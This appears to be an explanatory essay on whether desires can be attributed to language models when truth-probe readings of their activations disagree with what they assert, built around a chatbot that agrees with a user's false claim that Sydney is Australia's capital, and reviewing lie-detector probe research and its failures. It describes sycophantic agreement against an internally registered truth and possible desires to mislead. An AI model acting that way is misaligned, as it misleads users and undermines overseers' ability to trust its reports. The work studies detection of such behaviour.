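# Attributing Desires to Language Models Whose Internal Beliefs Differ from What They Say or Do

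## Belief, assertion and action in a language model, and why desire depends on belief

People explain one another's behaviour by citing beliefs and desires. For example, a woman puts the kettle on because she wants tea and believes that boiling water will help her make it. Philosophers and AI researchers now ask whether the behaviour of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can be explained in the same way. One difficulty is that a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity sometimes marks a statement as false while the model is asserting it. On the most widely held theory of desire, what an agent wants depends on what it believes, so such a model may seem to want different things depending on whether its beliefs are inferred from the classifier or from its assertions.

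Suppose a user tells a chatbot that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and the chatbot agrees, although the capital is Canberra. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, uses this case to separate two accounts of what happens inside the model. Under "blind agreement", training has taught the model to please users, and nothing in it distinguishes users' mistakes from correct claims. Under "registered-but-overridden", the model detects the error with the same machinery it applies to any false statement, but later stages of the computation produce agreement anyway. Pandey found evidence for the second account in twelve open-weight models (models anyone can download and inspect) from five companies. If a classifier reads the chatbot's internal activity during the Sydney exchange and returns "false", we still need to know what the classifier is detecting before we can say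 what the chatbot believes or what it wanted when it agreed.

### What a probe reads

A language model predicts what comes next in a text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes information from earlier tokens into each list, so that in "The capital of Australia is Sydney" the list for "Sydney" comes to contain information about "capital" and "Australia". The model uses the last token's final list to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

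A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular text, so they change with every prompt. Its weights are the numbers that determine how it computes, and they stay fixed during a conversation. Developers set the weights in two main phases. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of existing text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. In fine-tuning, people or other AI systems rate the model's answers, and further adjustments make highly rated answers more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) remark in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that fine-tuning makes models better at telling users what they want to hear, which is relevant to the Sydney case.

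A probe is a separate, much smaller program that takes only a model's activations as input, not the text, and predicts some property from them. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) illustrate the method with an experiment by Li and colleagues (2023), who trained a language model on lists of moves from Othello games without describing the board or the rules. They then trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each of the board's sixty-four squares was black, white or blank. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

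A truth probe does the same for truth and falsehood. The researcher runs many true and many false statements through the model, records the activations, and looks for a consistent difference between the two groups. One simple recipe takes *N* pairs of statements and averages the differences:

*d* = (1/*N*) Σ (*a*ᵢ⁺ − *a*ᵢ⁻)

Here *a*ᵢ⁺ is the list of activations for the false statement in pair *i*, and *a*ᵢ⁻ is the list for the true one. *d* is a direction in the space of possible activations. The further a new statement's activations lie along *d*, the more false it is scored. Pandey extracted directions by this kind of averaging, with 200 pairs of prompts for each task. Herrmann and Levinstein compare probing to scanning someone's brain while they consider a claim and inferring from the scan alone whether they believe it.

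The comparison is helpful, but it goes further than the evidence supports. A probe finds a difference in activations, which must meet further conditions to count as a belief. Pandey is also careful to use "lying" only for a measurable internal signal, without claiming anything about what a model knows or intends.

In the Sydney exchange, there is more than one candidate for what the chatbot believes. Its probed belief, which is what the truth probe's reading suggests it takes to be true, is that Sydney is not the capital. Its stated belief, which is what it asserts when it answers, is that Sydney is the capital.

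A model also has enacted beliefs, which are what would have to be true for its actions to make sense, given its apparent goals. The idea comes from interpretationism, a view associated with the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain it, a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever must be true for those actions to promote those goals. The system's internal workings do not directly matter. Suppose the user now asks the same chatbot, connected to a booking tool, for a flight to the Australian capital. Its enacted belief matches the probed one if it books Canberra, and matches its assertion if it books Sydney. An outside observer has access to both stated and enacted beliefs, and either can be called an "expressed belief" when contrasted with the probed one.

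### The action-based theory of desire

It is harder to say what the chatbot wants, partly because philosophers disagree about what wanting is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desire* (2009), the most widely held view ties desire to action. On a simple version of this view, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. A person can have this disposition without trying to get what she desires. Janet may crave a yellow mango but not be bothered to go shopping for one. She still seems disposed to get one, since she would if it were more convenient.

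The simple theory counts too many dispositions as desires. A woman who stutters is disposed to act in a way that produces stuttering, so the theory implies that she desires to stutter. Philosophers commonly repair it by adding a belief, so that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. The repaired theory doesn't imply that the woman desires to stutter, because she isn't acting on a belief about what stuttering will bring about. Janet's desire for a mango, by contrast, disposes her to open the fridge, walk to the shop or ask a friend, depending on where she thinks mangoes are. According to the encyclopedia, Michael Smith set out this version very clearly, first in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987).

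Dennis Stampe gave a counterexample to this repair. A tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will cause a double fault may, out of nerves, become disposed to serve that way. The player has the belief and the disposition but no desire to double-fault. Some philosophers answer that a desire is a state whose function is to produce certain actions, and that causing double faults is not the function of a belief about them. A language model might likewise represent an outcome and tend to bring it about without wanting it.

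Other theories of desire do not make action central. Some define desire by pleasure, and at least one defender of that view, Galen Strawson, holds that desire requires consciousness. If he is right, we cannot establish that a model has desires without first establishing that it is conscious. Timothy Schroeder identifies desires with mechanisms of reward-based learning, a definition that does not mention beliefs about how to get what one wants. On holistic theories, a state is a desire if it has enough of the usual features of desire. One of these features is a disposition to do what one believes will get one what one wants, so belief still matters.

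Belief also matters for people who don't define desire as a disposition. Grant and Phillips-Brown, in *Getting what you want*, assume only that agents are disposed to do what they believe will satisfy their desires. In their example, Millie says she wants some milk but leaves the milk in the fridge because she believes it has spoiled. They conclude that drinking spoiled milk would not satisfy her desire. If she didn't believe the milk had spoiled, leaving it there would look like evidence that she doesn't want milk.

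Robert Stalnaker defines desire and belief in terms of each other in *Inquiry* (1984), in a passage that Goldstein and Levinstein quote. A desire that P is a disposition towards actions that "would tend to bring it about that P" in a world where the agent's beliefs were true. A belief that P is a disposition towards actions that "would tend to satisfy one's desires, whatever they are" in a world where P and the agent's other beliefs were true. Anyone who infers a desire from behaviour therefore has to hold some belief, the belief input, fixed.

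### Whether models have desires at all

Researchers disagree about whether language models have the dispositions these definitions require. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models have robust internal representations of the world, but that beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for those inconclusive. Some of the best evidence for such dispositions comes from coding agents, which are language models connected to software tools. They break a large objective into smaller ones, write and test code across many files, and change course when a plan fails. However, a user's prompt sets the agent's goals, and each session typically starts with no memory of earlier ones. Small changes in a prompt's wording can also greatly change a model's behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein call this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that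 models have beliefs and desires.

Goldstein and Levinstein sketch two replies to this objection. Perhaps each session creates a separate short-lived agent, one that wants to win at chess and another that wants to write a poem. Or perhaps a single steady goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the varied outputs, and the model often says things it does not believe. On the second reply, a model that looks too erratic to want anything in particular when we assume it believes what it says might in fact have one quite stable desire. But nobody has shown that such a desire exists, and Goldstein and Levinstein ask for more research on how far models' strategies survive changes of prompt. Any conclusion about a model's desires drawn from a gap between its probed and expressed beliefs holds only if the model has desires.

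### Why behaviour alone fixes neither belief nor desire

Stalnaker's paired definitions also raise an older worry about circularity. In the early and mid-twentieth century, behaviourist philosophers hoped to translate talk of mental states into talk of dispositions to behave. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach both objected in 1957 that no mental state produces any particular behaviour by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Functionalism* (2004) gives the example of Gene, who believes that it is going to rain but takes no umbrella because he enjoys singing in the rain. A man who hates getting wet but believes that the day will be dry would also take no umbrella.

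Assertion has the same weakness. Schlosser, in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, considers the proposal that someone believes a claim if and only if she would assert it when asked. But she might believe the claim and not want to say so. A proper account of belief must therefore mention desire, and vice versa, so neither can be explained without the other.

Functionalists, who identify a mental state by its causal role, have a standard answer, which David Lewis developed from a technique of Frank Ramsey's. It defines the states together. One writes down a theory of how they interact, replaces each mental term with a variable, and asserts that something fills each place. A toy version for the umbrella might run:

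∃*x* ∃*y* (rainy forecasts tend to cause *x*, and *x* and *y* together tend to cause taking an umbrella)

Someone believes that it will rain if she is in the state that fills the place of *x*, and wants to stay dry if she is in the state that fills the place of *y*. The definition is no longer circular, because the formula contains no mental words. The method defines beliefs and desires in terms of states inside the agent, but an observer who sees only whether Gene carries an umbrella still can't tell which beliefs and desires Gene has.

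With people, investigators often get round this by assuming a desire. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a payment scheme based on the Brier score, a measure of a forecast's accuracy. A forecaster announces a probability *x* that some claim is true, and receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if it is true and 1 − *x*² dollars if it is false. If her real degree of belief is *p*, she expects to receive

1 − *p*(1 − *x*)² − (1 − *p*)*x*²

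which is largest when *x* equals *p*. Someone who is 70% confident expects 79 cents if she says so and only 70 cents if she pretends to be certain. Honesty pays, provided that she wants the money. Decision theorists can do without even that assumption, since their theorems recover beliefs and desires together from an agent's preferences, but the preferences have to be numerous and orderly.

Both methods are hard to apply to language models. Models can't receive the payment, and Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that they would care about it if they could. It is also unclear whether models have preferences. In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein could also say that models do no long-term planning. This is no longer true of the coding agents, but there is still less behavioural evidence about models than about people.

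Language models are easier to examine internally than people are. Researchers can read every activation, change some of them in the middle of a run (an intervention) to see what happens to the output, and restart the model as often as they like with no memory of the last attempt. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for beliefs in the model's internal states. With the payment scheme, researchers assume a desire in order to infer a belief, whereas a truth probe is meant to identify the belief first, without any assumption about what the model wants, which would leave the desire as the only unknown.

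This works when the probe, the assertion and the action agree, because all three then supply the same belief. In the Sydney exchange they disagree, and the action-based theory gives no rule for choosing among them. Grant and Phillips-Brown quote Stampe's 1994 remark that a desire disposes an agent to actions that would satisfy it "provided the agent's operative beliefs were true". This narrows the question a little, but it is not obvious which of the chatbot's beliefs was operative. The probed belief did not stop it from agreeing with the user, and the stated belief may reflect the user's insistence more than anything the model represents about Australia.

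## How the same answer implies different desires under different beliefs

The chatbot in the Sydney exchange seems to want either to inform its user or to mislead them, depending on which belief we attribute to it. A short calculation shows how much the attributed belief matters. It uses a method that cognitive scientists developed to model how people work out one another's goals. They start with a rule that predicts an agent's actions from its beliefs and desires, then use that rule to infer the desire from the action.

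### From actions back to desires

*Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) describes a student called Harold who crosses campus one Sunday and finds the library locked. He probably wants a book and falsely believes that the library is open. But he might be almost certain that it is closed and need the book so badly that he tries anyway. If he is carrying a book that is due back the next day, he may know that the library is closed and only want to use the drop box. If he came to get a book, then the less confident we think he was that the library was open, the more we have to assume he wanted the book.

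*Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks* (Muchovej, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses an even simpler case. John wants some fruit. He is standing next to a closed box but walks fifty steps to a covered basket. This suggests that he prefers oranges if he believes the box holds apples and the basket holds oranges, but that he prefers apples if he believes the opposite.

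To put numbers on inferences like these, Baker and his co-authors assume that agents usually, but not always, choose what they expect to work best:

P(action | belief, desire) ∝ exp(β × expected utility)

An action's expected utility is how well it would satisfy the desire, averaged over the possibilities and weighted by how probable the agent thinks each one is. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so we divide by the total for all the available actions to get probabilities that add up to 1. β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. At β = 0, the agent chooses at random, and when β is large, it almost always takes the action with the highest expected utility. This is a numerical model related to the action-based theory of desire.

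Bayes' rule then takes us from the action to the desire:

P(desire | action, belief) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) × P(desire)

The last term is the prior, which is how probable the desire seemed before anyone saw the action. (In this form, the rule assumes that the belief alone does not make any of the desires more likely.)

The earliest version of this model did not represent beliefs separately. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed people animations of agents moving through mazes, and assumed that each agent could see the whole maze and so knew its layout. The 2011 experiment dropped that assumption. Participants watched a hungry student walk past a Korean food truck, look behind a building, see a Lebanese truck there and go back to the Korean one. They tended to conclude that he most wanted a Mexican truck, which was nowhere in the scene,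 and had expected to find it behind the building. The model's estimates of what the student wanted correlated with people's ratings at 0.90, compared with only 0.67 for a version of the model that assumed he always knew where the trucks were.

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) found a similar gap across 73 scenarios, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.72. So people seem to account for false beliefs when they attribute desires. But the correlations don't show whether those attributions are correct, because the hungry student was a shape on a screen and had no real desires to check them against.

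### The Sydney exchange, step by step

Suppose that the chatbot has two possible answers, "Sydney" and "Canberra", and that one of the two cities is the capital. The user has said Sydney but is trusting, and will end up believing whatever the chatbot says. The chatbot has one of three desires:

- to inform, which it satisfies if the user ends up with a true belief;
- to agree, which it satisfies if its answer matches what the user said;
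- to mislead, which it satisfies if the user ends up with a false belief.

Satisfying the desire is worth 1 and failing to satisfy it is worth 0. We start by treating the three desires as equally likely and set β to 4. We chose these numbers for illustration, not from measurements of any model.

When there are only two answers, the rule for predicting actions simplifies. If *D* is the expected utility of saying "Sydney" minus that of saying "Canberra", then

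P("Sydney") = 1 / (1 + exp(−4*D*))

The first case uses the probed belief, assumed here to be 95% confidence in Canberra. A chatbot that wants to inform expects to succeed with probability 0.05 if it says "Sydney" and 0.95 if it says "Canberra". *D* is therefore 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.90, and the chance that it says "Sydney" is 1 / (1 + exp(3.6)), or about 0.027. For a chatbot that wants to mislead, the two expected utilities are swapped, so *D* is 0.90 and the chance is about 0.973. A chatbot that wants to agree is certain to succeed only if it says "Sydney" and certain to fail otherwise, so *D* is 1 and the chance is about 0.982.

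The priors are equal, so they cancel out. The probability of each desire is its likelihood divided by the sum of all three likelihoods, which is 1.982. This gives about 0.01 for informing (0.027 / 1.982), 0.50 for agreeing and 0.49 for misleading.

If we instead use the expressed belief, which here is the stated one, and assume the chatbot is 95% confident that the answer is Sydney, the figures for informing and misleading swap.

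| Desire | Chance of "Sydney", probed belief | Probability of desire | Chance of "Sydney", stated belief | Probability of desire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To inform | 0.027 | 0.01 | 0.973 | 0.49 |
| To agree | 0.982 | 0.50 | 0.982 | 0.50 |
| To mislead | 0.973 | 0.49 | 0.027 | 0.01 |

The desire to agree is equally likely either way, because a chatbot can match what the user said without having any view about Australia.

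Setting β to 1 makes the chatbot much more erratic, which weakens the pattern but doesn't change it. The probed belief then gives 0.17 for informing, 0.42 for agreeing and 0.41 for misleading. Baker and colleagues got their best fit in 2017 with a β of 2.5, but the right value depends on the utility scale, so one can't simply apply theirs to a chatbot.

The assumption that the user trusts the chatbot matters more. If the chatbot instead expects the user to ignore its answer, a desire to inform or mislead gives it no reason to prefer either answer, so a chatbot with either desire says "Sydney" half the time. When it does say "Sydney", the probability is 0.25 that it wants to inform, 0.25 that it wants to mislead and 0.50 that it wants to agree, whatever it believes about the capital. To infer a desire to mislead, we therefore need to know both what the chatbot believes about the capital and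 how it expects its answer to affect the user. A truth probe on the capital measures only the first.

### When the user says Canberra

Suppose another trusting user says the capital is Canberra, and the chatbot agrees again. If its desire is the same in both exchanges, we can multiply the chances of the two answers.

On the probed belief, which is still 95% confidence in Canberra, the products are:

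- to inform: 0.027 × 0.973 ≈ 0.026
- to agree: 0.982 × 0.982 ≈ 0.964
- to mislead: 0.973 × 0.027 ≈ 0.026

They add up to about 1.016. The probability that the chatbot wants to agree rises to about 0.95, and the probabilities that it wants to inform or to mislead each fall to about 0.025. A chatbot that wanted to mislead would probably have told the second user "Sydney".

The stated belief changes along with the answer, from 95% confidence in Sydney to 95% confidence in Canberra, so both of the chatbot's answers look like honest reports. Informing has a product of 0.973 × 0.973 ≈ 0.948, agreeing has 0.964 as before, and misleading has only 0.0007. Dividing by the total gives about 0.495 for informing and 0.504 for agreeing, so the second exchange barely separates them.

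Using the probed belief improves the result because that belief stays fixed while the user's opinion changes, whether or not it is right about Australia. If we held the chatbot's belief at 95% confidence in *Sydney* throughout both exchanges, agreeing would again come out at 0.95. Experiments on sycophancy have to establish whether a real model's internal signal stays fixed in this way.

We also assumed that one agent with one desire gave both answers. Goldstein and Levinstein suggested that each session might create a separate short-lived agent. If so, the second answer is evidence about a different agent, and we return to the near tie between wanting to agree and wanting to mislead in the Sydney exchange.

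### What the two beliefs can and cannot show

A divergence between probed and stated belief is strong evidence against a plain desire to inform, but much weaker evidence for a desire to mislead. The probability of misleading reached 0.49 largely because we gave it the same prior as the other desires. Suppose we had instead given misleading a prior of 1% and split the remaining 99% equally between informing and agreeing. Given the probed belief, the answer "Sydney" would then raise the probability of misleading to only about 2%, and that of agreeing to about 96%.

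The list of desires is also too short. Bayes' rule divides probability only among the desires we list, and a chatbot might say "Sydney" to earn a high rating or end the conversation. It might also want two things at once. If it cares equally about informing and agreeing, the expected utility is 0.525 for "Sydney" (half of 0.05 plus half of 1) and 0.475 for "Canberra" (half of 0.95), and it says "Sydney" about 55% of the time. A chatbot could therefore assert something it represents as false while caring as much about informing its user as about anything else. To tell these possibilities apart, we need tests in which the desires favour different answers, as in the exchange about Canberra.

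Using the stated belief is worse, because if we infer a speaker's belief from each assertion, every speaker is sincere by definition. Suppose a car dealer knows that a car's brakes are faulty and tells a buyer that they work. We would conclude that he believes the brakes work, and so probably wants either to inform the buyer or to please him. If he told another lie, we would count it as another honest report. With β at 4 and 95% confidence, each lie divides the odds that he wants to mislead rather than inform by about 37.

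Assertions can still be evidence of belief. If the dealer told his mechanic last week that the brakes were faulty, we can use that assertion to interpret what he says to the buyer. The reasoning becomes circular when we infer the belief from the same statement we are trying to explain. Enacted beliefs raise a similar problem. We infer them from an action by assuming what the agent's goals are, so we can't then use them to infer those goals from the same action.

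### Why any behaviour fits many desires

So far we have assumed that the chatbot tends to choose actions that serve its desires. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what happens without such an assumption. The paper is about AI systems that learn human preferences by watching people, but its argument applies to any agent.

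They divide an agent into a reward function *R*, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains everything about how the agent pursues its goals, including its biases and mistakes. A pair (*p*, *R*) fits the observed behaviour π if *p*(*R*) = π. Their first theorem is that for any behaviour π and any reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that (*p*, *R*) fits π. To prove it, they choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. Observing the agent for longer doesn't help, because the theorem assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

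A chatbot that agrees with everyone might want nothing and have a planner that produces agreement regardless. It might want, at every moment, to do exactly what it does, and have a planner that picks whatever it wants most. Or it might want to avoid exactly what it does, and have a planner that always picks the worst option. All three explanations fit the chatbot's behavior perfectly, but none is useful.

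Preferring simple explanations does not rule out these three odd pairs of planner and reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. They prove that, in any reasonable programming language, the three pairs are among the simplest that fit. They also argue, but do not prove, that any pair we would find sensible is more complicated, because it has to record in detail where the agent is biased and by how much.

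Choosing the simplest explanation does not even distinguish a desire from its opposite. For any reward function and planner that together fit the behaviour, Armstrong and Mindermann construct another pair by reversing both, and the new pair is about equally simple. We can do the same in the Sydney exchange by making β negative. With β at −4, a chatbot that wants to inform favours the answer it expects to serve that desire *worst*. If it holds the probed belief, it says "Sydney" with probability 0.973, exactly as a chatbot that wants to mislead and chooses well would. Correct answers to everyday questions would not settle which desire the chatbot has, because they could come from a competent desire to inform or an incompetent desire to mislead.

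Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring an agent's preferences requires "normative assumptions" about what it is likely to want or how rationally it acts, which no amount of observation could supply. People must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want. One such assumption is that β is positive. Some methods for inferring what language models are trained to pursue make a similar one. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) estimates a range of reward functions that fit a model's behaviour, instead of picking one, and uses the width of the range to measure the ambiguity. But it calculates the chance of preferring one output to another with the same kind of two-option formula as in the Sydney exchange, so the range leaves out reward functions that would fit only if the model chose badly on purpose.

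### How far an independent belief helps

Just as behaviour cannot settle what an agent wants, it cannot always settle what the agent believes, even when the goal is known. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* with an imagined medical AI that chooses between two treatments and aims for the best average outcome. An observer can see the effects of both treatments on ordinary patients, and the AI predicts those effects correctly. Two different internal models of the disease fit all the data but give different predictions for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. On one model, treatment 1 succeeds with 80% of these patients and treatment 0 with 20%. On the other, treatment 0 succeeds with 80% and treatment 1 with 40%. The observer therefore cannot tell which treatment the AI would think better for these patients.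 In other cases, behaviour narrows the possibilities enough to rule out some choices.

Looking inside an agent can reveal more about its desires than watching its behavior alone. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. Her hand is so strong that she can lose only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want Bob's money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his manner, that he probably will. The two desires are exact opposites for this hand, but the call fits both. If we could see that Alice's decision rests on a high estimate of her chances, we could conclude that she wants the money.

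In the Sydney exchange, a probed belief would let us decide whether the model wanted to inform or mislead, just as Alice's estimate lets us decide whether she wanted money or charm. Both inferences still assume that the agent chooses sensibly given its beliefs, so they don't rule out the reversed explanations. Relying on this assumption seems a fairly small concession, since we make it about everyone we talk to.

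In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, move through a small grid towards a goal square. They used probes to reconstruct a rough map from the model's activations, including its own position and the goal's, and compared its moves with both that map and the actual grid. The moves were broadly consistent with the map. Comparing the moves with the map is useful because a wrong turn on the actual grid may be a sensible one on a mistaken map, and an observer who ignored the map might conclude that the model was not pursuing the goal.

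In one version of the task, the grid contained a key but no door for it to open. The model still picked up the key on 17% of its runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. We can't tell from this behaviour alone whether the model was attracted to keys in themselves or treated this one as useful for reaching the goal. A probe for whether the model represented a locked door might help to decide, but the belief it indicates for the same move could depend on when the researcher takes the reading. Arghal and colleagues found that activations from before the model reasoned about its move preserved more of the general layout, while those from afterwards were more focused on the next step.

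Armstrong and Mindermann point out that reading Alice's poker-playing algorithm helps only if a variable labelled as her chance of winning really is her estimate of that chance. The blog post *Learning human preferences* builds on this by distinguishing how an agent's parts are connected from what each part does. In a simple diagram of an agent, swapping the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" changes none of the connections. To rule out the swap, researchers have to add assumptions about what beliefs and preferences are like, for instance that preferences change much more slowly than beliefs. Each added assumption reduces the number of ways to label the parts. Researchers using a truth probe likewise need a reason to label the direction it finds "what the model believes", since that direction might instead track, say, what most people would accept.

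## When a truth probe's reading counts as a belief

The calculations above treated a truth probe's reading as what the chatbot believed about Australia. But several early probes tracked properties of sentences other than truth, and later ones still fail in some settings where models assert falsehoods.

### Training and testing a truth probe

To train a truth probe on statements labelled true or false, researchers usually take the activations for each statement's last token at one layer, because only that token's list can draw on the whole sentence. The probe turns that list, *a*, into a score between 0 and 1. In the simplest kind of probe, the score is

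*p* = σ(θ · *a* + *b*)

where θ is a direction in the space of activations, *b* is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts θ and *b* to bring the scores closer to 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones. Researchers then test the probe on statements they left out of the training, ideally about a different topic.

Researchers often report a truth probe's performance as an AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. A probe with an AUROC near 0 also separates the two groups well, but it scores false statements above true ones.

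Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used labelled statements in this way. They collected 6,084 statements on six topics, including animals, cities and inventions, then trained probes on five topics and tested them on the sixth. The probes did well, which suggested that they detected something more general than facts about particular topics.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already found a way to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". If the probe gives the two sentences scores of *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, training tries to minimise

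(*p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term penalises scores that don't add up to 1, since exactly one sentence in each pair is true. The second stops the probe from scoring everything 0.5. The method often reached over 80% accuracy and was slightly more accurate than the models' own answers. That was early evidence that a model could represent a statement as true while calling it false, or the reverse.

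The scores do not measure how confident a model is. A probe that gives a pair scores of 0.6 and 0.4 has a loss of 0.16, and training can reduce that to 0.0001 by moving the scores to 0.99 and 0.01, however unsure the model is. Probes trained on labels have a similar problem, because training penalises the probe's mistakes and leaves the language model unchanged. So a score of 0.95 for "Canberra is the capital" would not justify the 95% confidence we assumed earlier.

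### The problem with "not"

In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann, the philosophers who later wrote *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, rebuilt both kinds of probe on a model from Meta. When they added negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", five of the six probes trained only on sentences without negation did worse than chance. Adding 550 negated statements about companies to the training data did not fix the problem. They report that accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

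The probes trained without labels had accuracies between 50% and 57%, where 50% was the lowest possible score. Some only detected which sentence in each pair contained "not". A probe that gives every sentence without "not" a score of 1 and every sentence with it a score of 0 has a loss of zero, regardless of which sentences are true.

Many other properties can be mistaken for truth in this way. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that arbitrary features satisfy the consistency test used in contrast-consistent search. Training a probe on labeled statements doesn't solve the problem, because researchers can label only statements whose truth they are sure of, and nearly all of those are also widely believed, easy to check online and accepted by scientists. A probe could learn any of these properties instead of truth and still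 classify the labeled statements correctly.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) responded by training probes on simple statements and their opposites. In the larger Llama 2 models, probes trained only on number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words as true or false with over 95% accuracy.

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the probes were just detecting plausible text. France is the most probable country to follow "The city of Paris is not in", but it makes the sentence false. Among negated statements about Spanish words, the correlation between truth and probability was −0.89. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets like this one, so the models represented something about truth beyond plausibility. But Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they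 couldn't distinguish whether a statement was true from whether it was "commonly believed", because all their statements were uncontroversial.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) explained why negation had caused so much trouble. In *Truth is Universal*, they found that models separate true from false statements along two directions. One is a general truth direction, *g*. The other, *s*, is sensitive to negation, and points towards truth for ordinary statements and towards falsehood for negated ones. In simplified form, a statement's activations are

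*a* ≈ *m* + *tg* + *tns*

where *m* is the average for the topic, *t* is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *n* is +1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one.

A probe that has seen only ordinary statements learns the combined direction *g* + *s*. A true negated statement lies at *g* − *s* from the average, so its score along the probe's direction is

(*g* + *s*) · (*g* − *s*) = |*g*|² − |*s*|²

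If the two directions are equally strong, the score is zero and the probe does no better than chance. If *s* is stronger, the score is negative and the probe labels true negated statements as false and false ones as true.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how to train a probe that avoids this. Researchers fit one direction for truth and another for whether the sentence contains a negation, then train a small classifier on each statement's position along both. The version by Bürger and his co-authors classified 94% of simple statements correctly. In more realistic scenarios where the model itself generated the lies, it was right 95% of the time, compared with 79% for an ordinary probe and 73% for contrast-consistent search. However, Bürger said in an online discussion of the paper that they couldn't rule out that their general truth direction was a combination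 of other features.

### Accuracy, coherence and uniformity

Herrmann and Levinstein propose that an internal representation is belief-like to the extent that it meets four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. We can apply each to the Sydney exchange.

Accuracy requires the probe's readings to be mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs, because beliefs should help explain why a model does its tasks well, and mostly false ones wouldn't. In the Sydney exchange, we also need evidence that this particular chatbot knows the capital of Australia. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) checked for such knowledge by asking the model each question five times while it was acting as an ordinary helpful assistant, with no incentive to lie. They kept only the questions it answered correctly. Using these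 assertions as evidence of belief isn't circular, because they come from a different occasion, like the car dealer's remark to his mechanic.

Coherence requires the probe's readings to be consistent with one another. If the probe marks "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as false, it should mark "Sydney is not the capital of Australia" as true, and rewording either sentence should not change the reading. It should also mark "Canberra is the capital of Australia and Paris is in France" as true if it marks both parts as true. If it marked both "Sydney is the capital" and "Canberra is the capital" as false, it might be responding to something else about the conversation, such as the user's insistence.

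Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must also be stable over time. The comparison of the two users in the previous section assumed some stability.

Uniformity requires the same way of decoding truth to work across different subjects. This condition is practical, because a model might track truth differently from one subject to another, in a way researchers could never read reliably. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that truth directions emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks and later ones for reasoning tasks. Instructing a model to judge whether statements were correct also changed the directions and how well the probes generalised.

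A probe applied to the Sydney exchange must also work in conversations where the model says something false. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that probes generalized well between short conversations that ended with a lie, but poorly to longer ones in which the lie came earlier. Adding a fixed phrase to the end of every conversation helped considerably.

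Von Klinski and his co-authors tested eight existing probes, some aimed at deception more broadly, on models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the first test, the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from a character. Most probes had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B, but they could have achieved this just by detecting the instruction to play a character.

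The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same instruction. The score of a probe from Cooney's *Did you lie?* (2026), which is read after the model is asked whether it has just lied, fell from 0.901 to 0.328. The score of a probe trained on true and false statements in a chat format fell only from 0.899 to 0.885.

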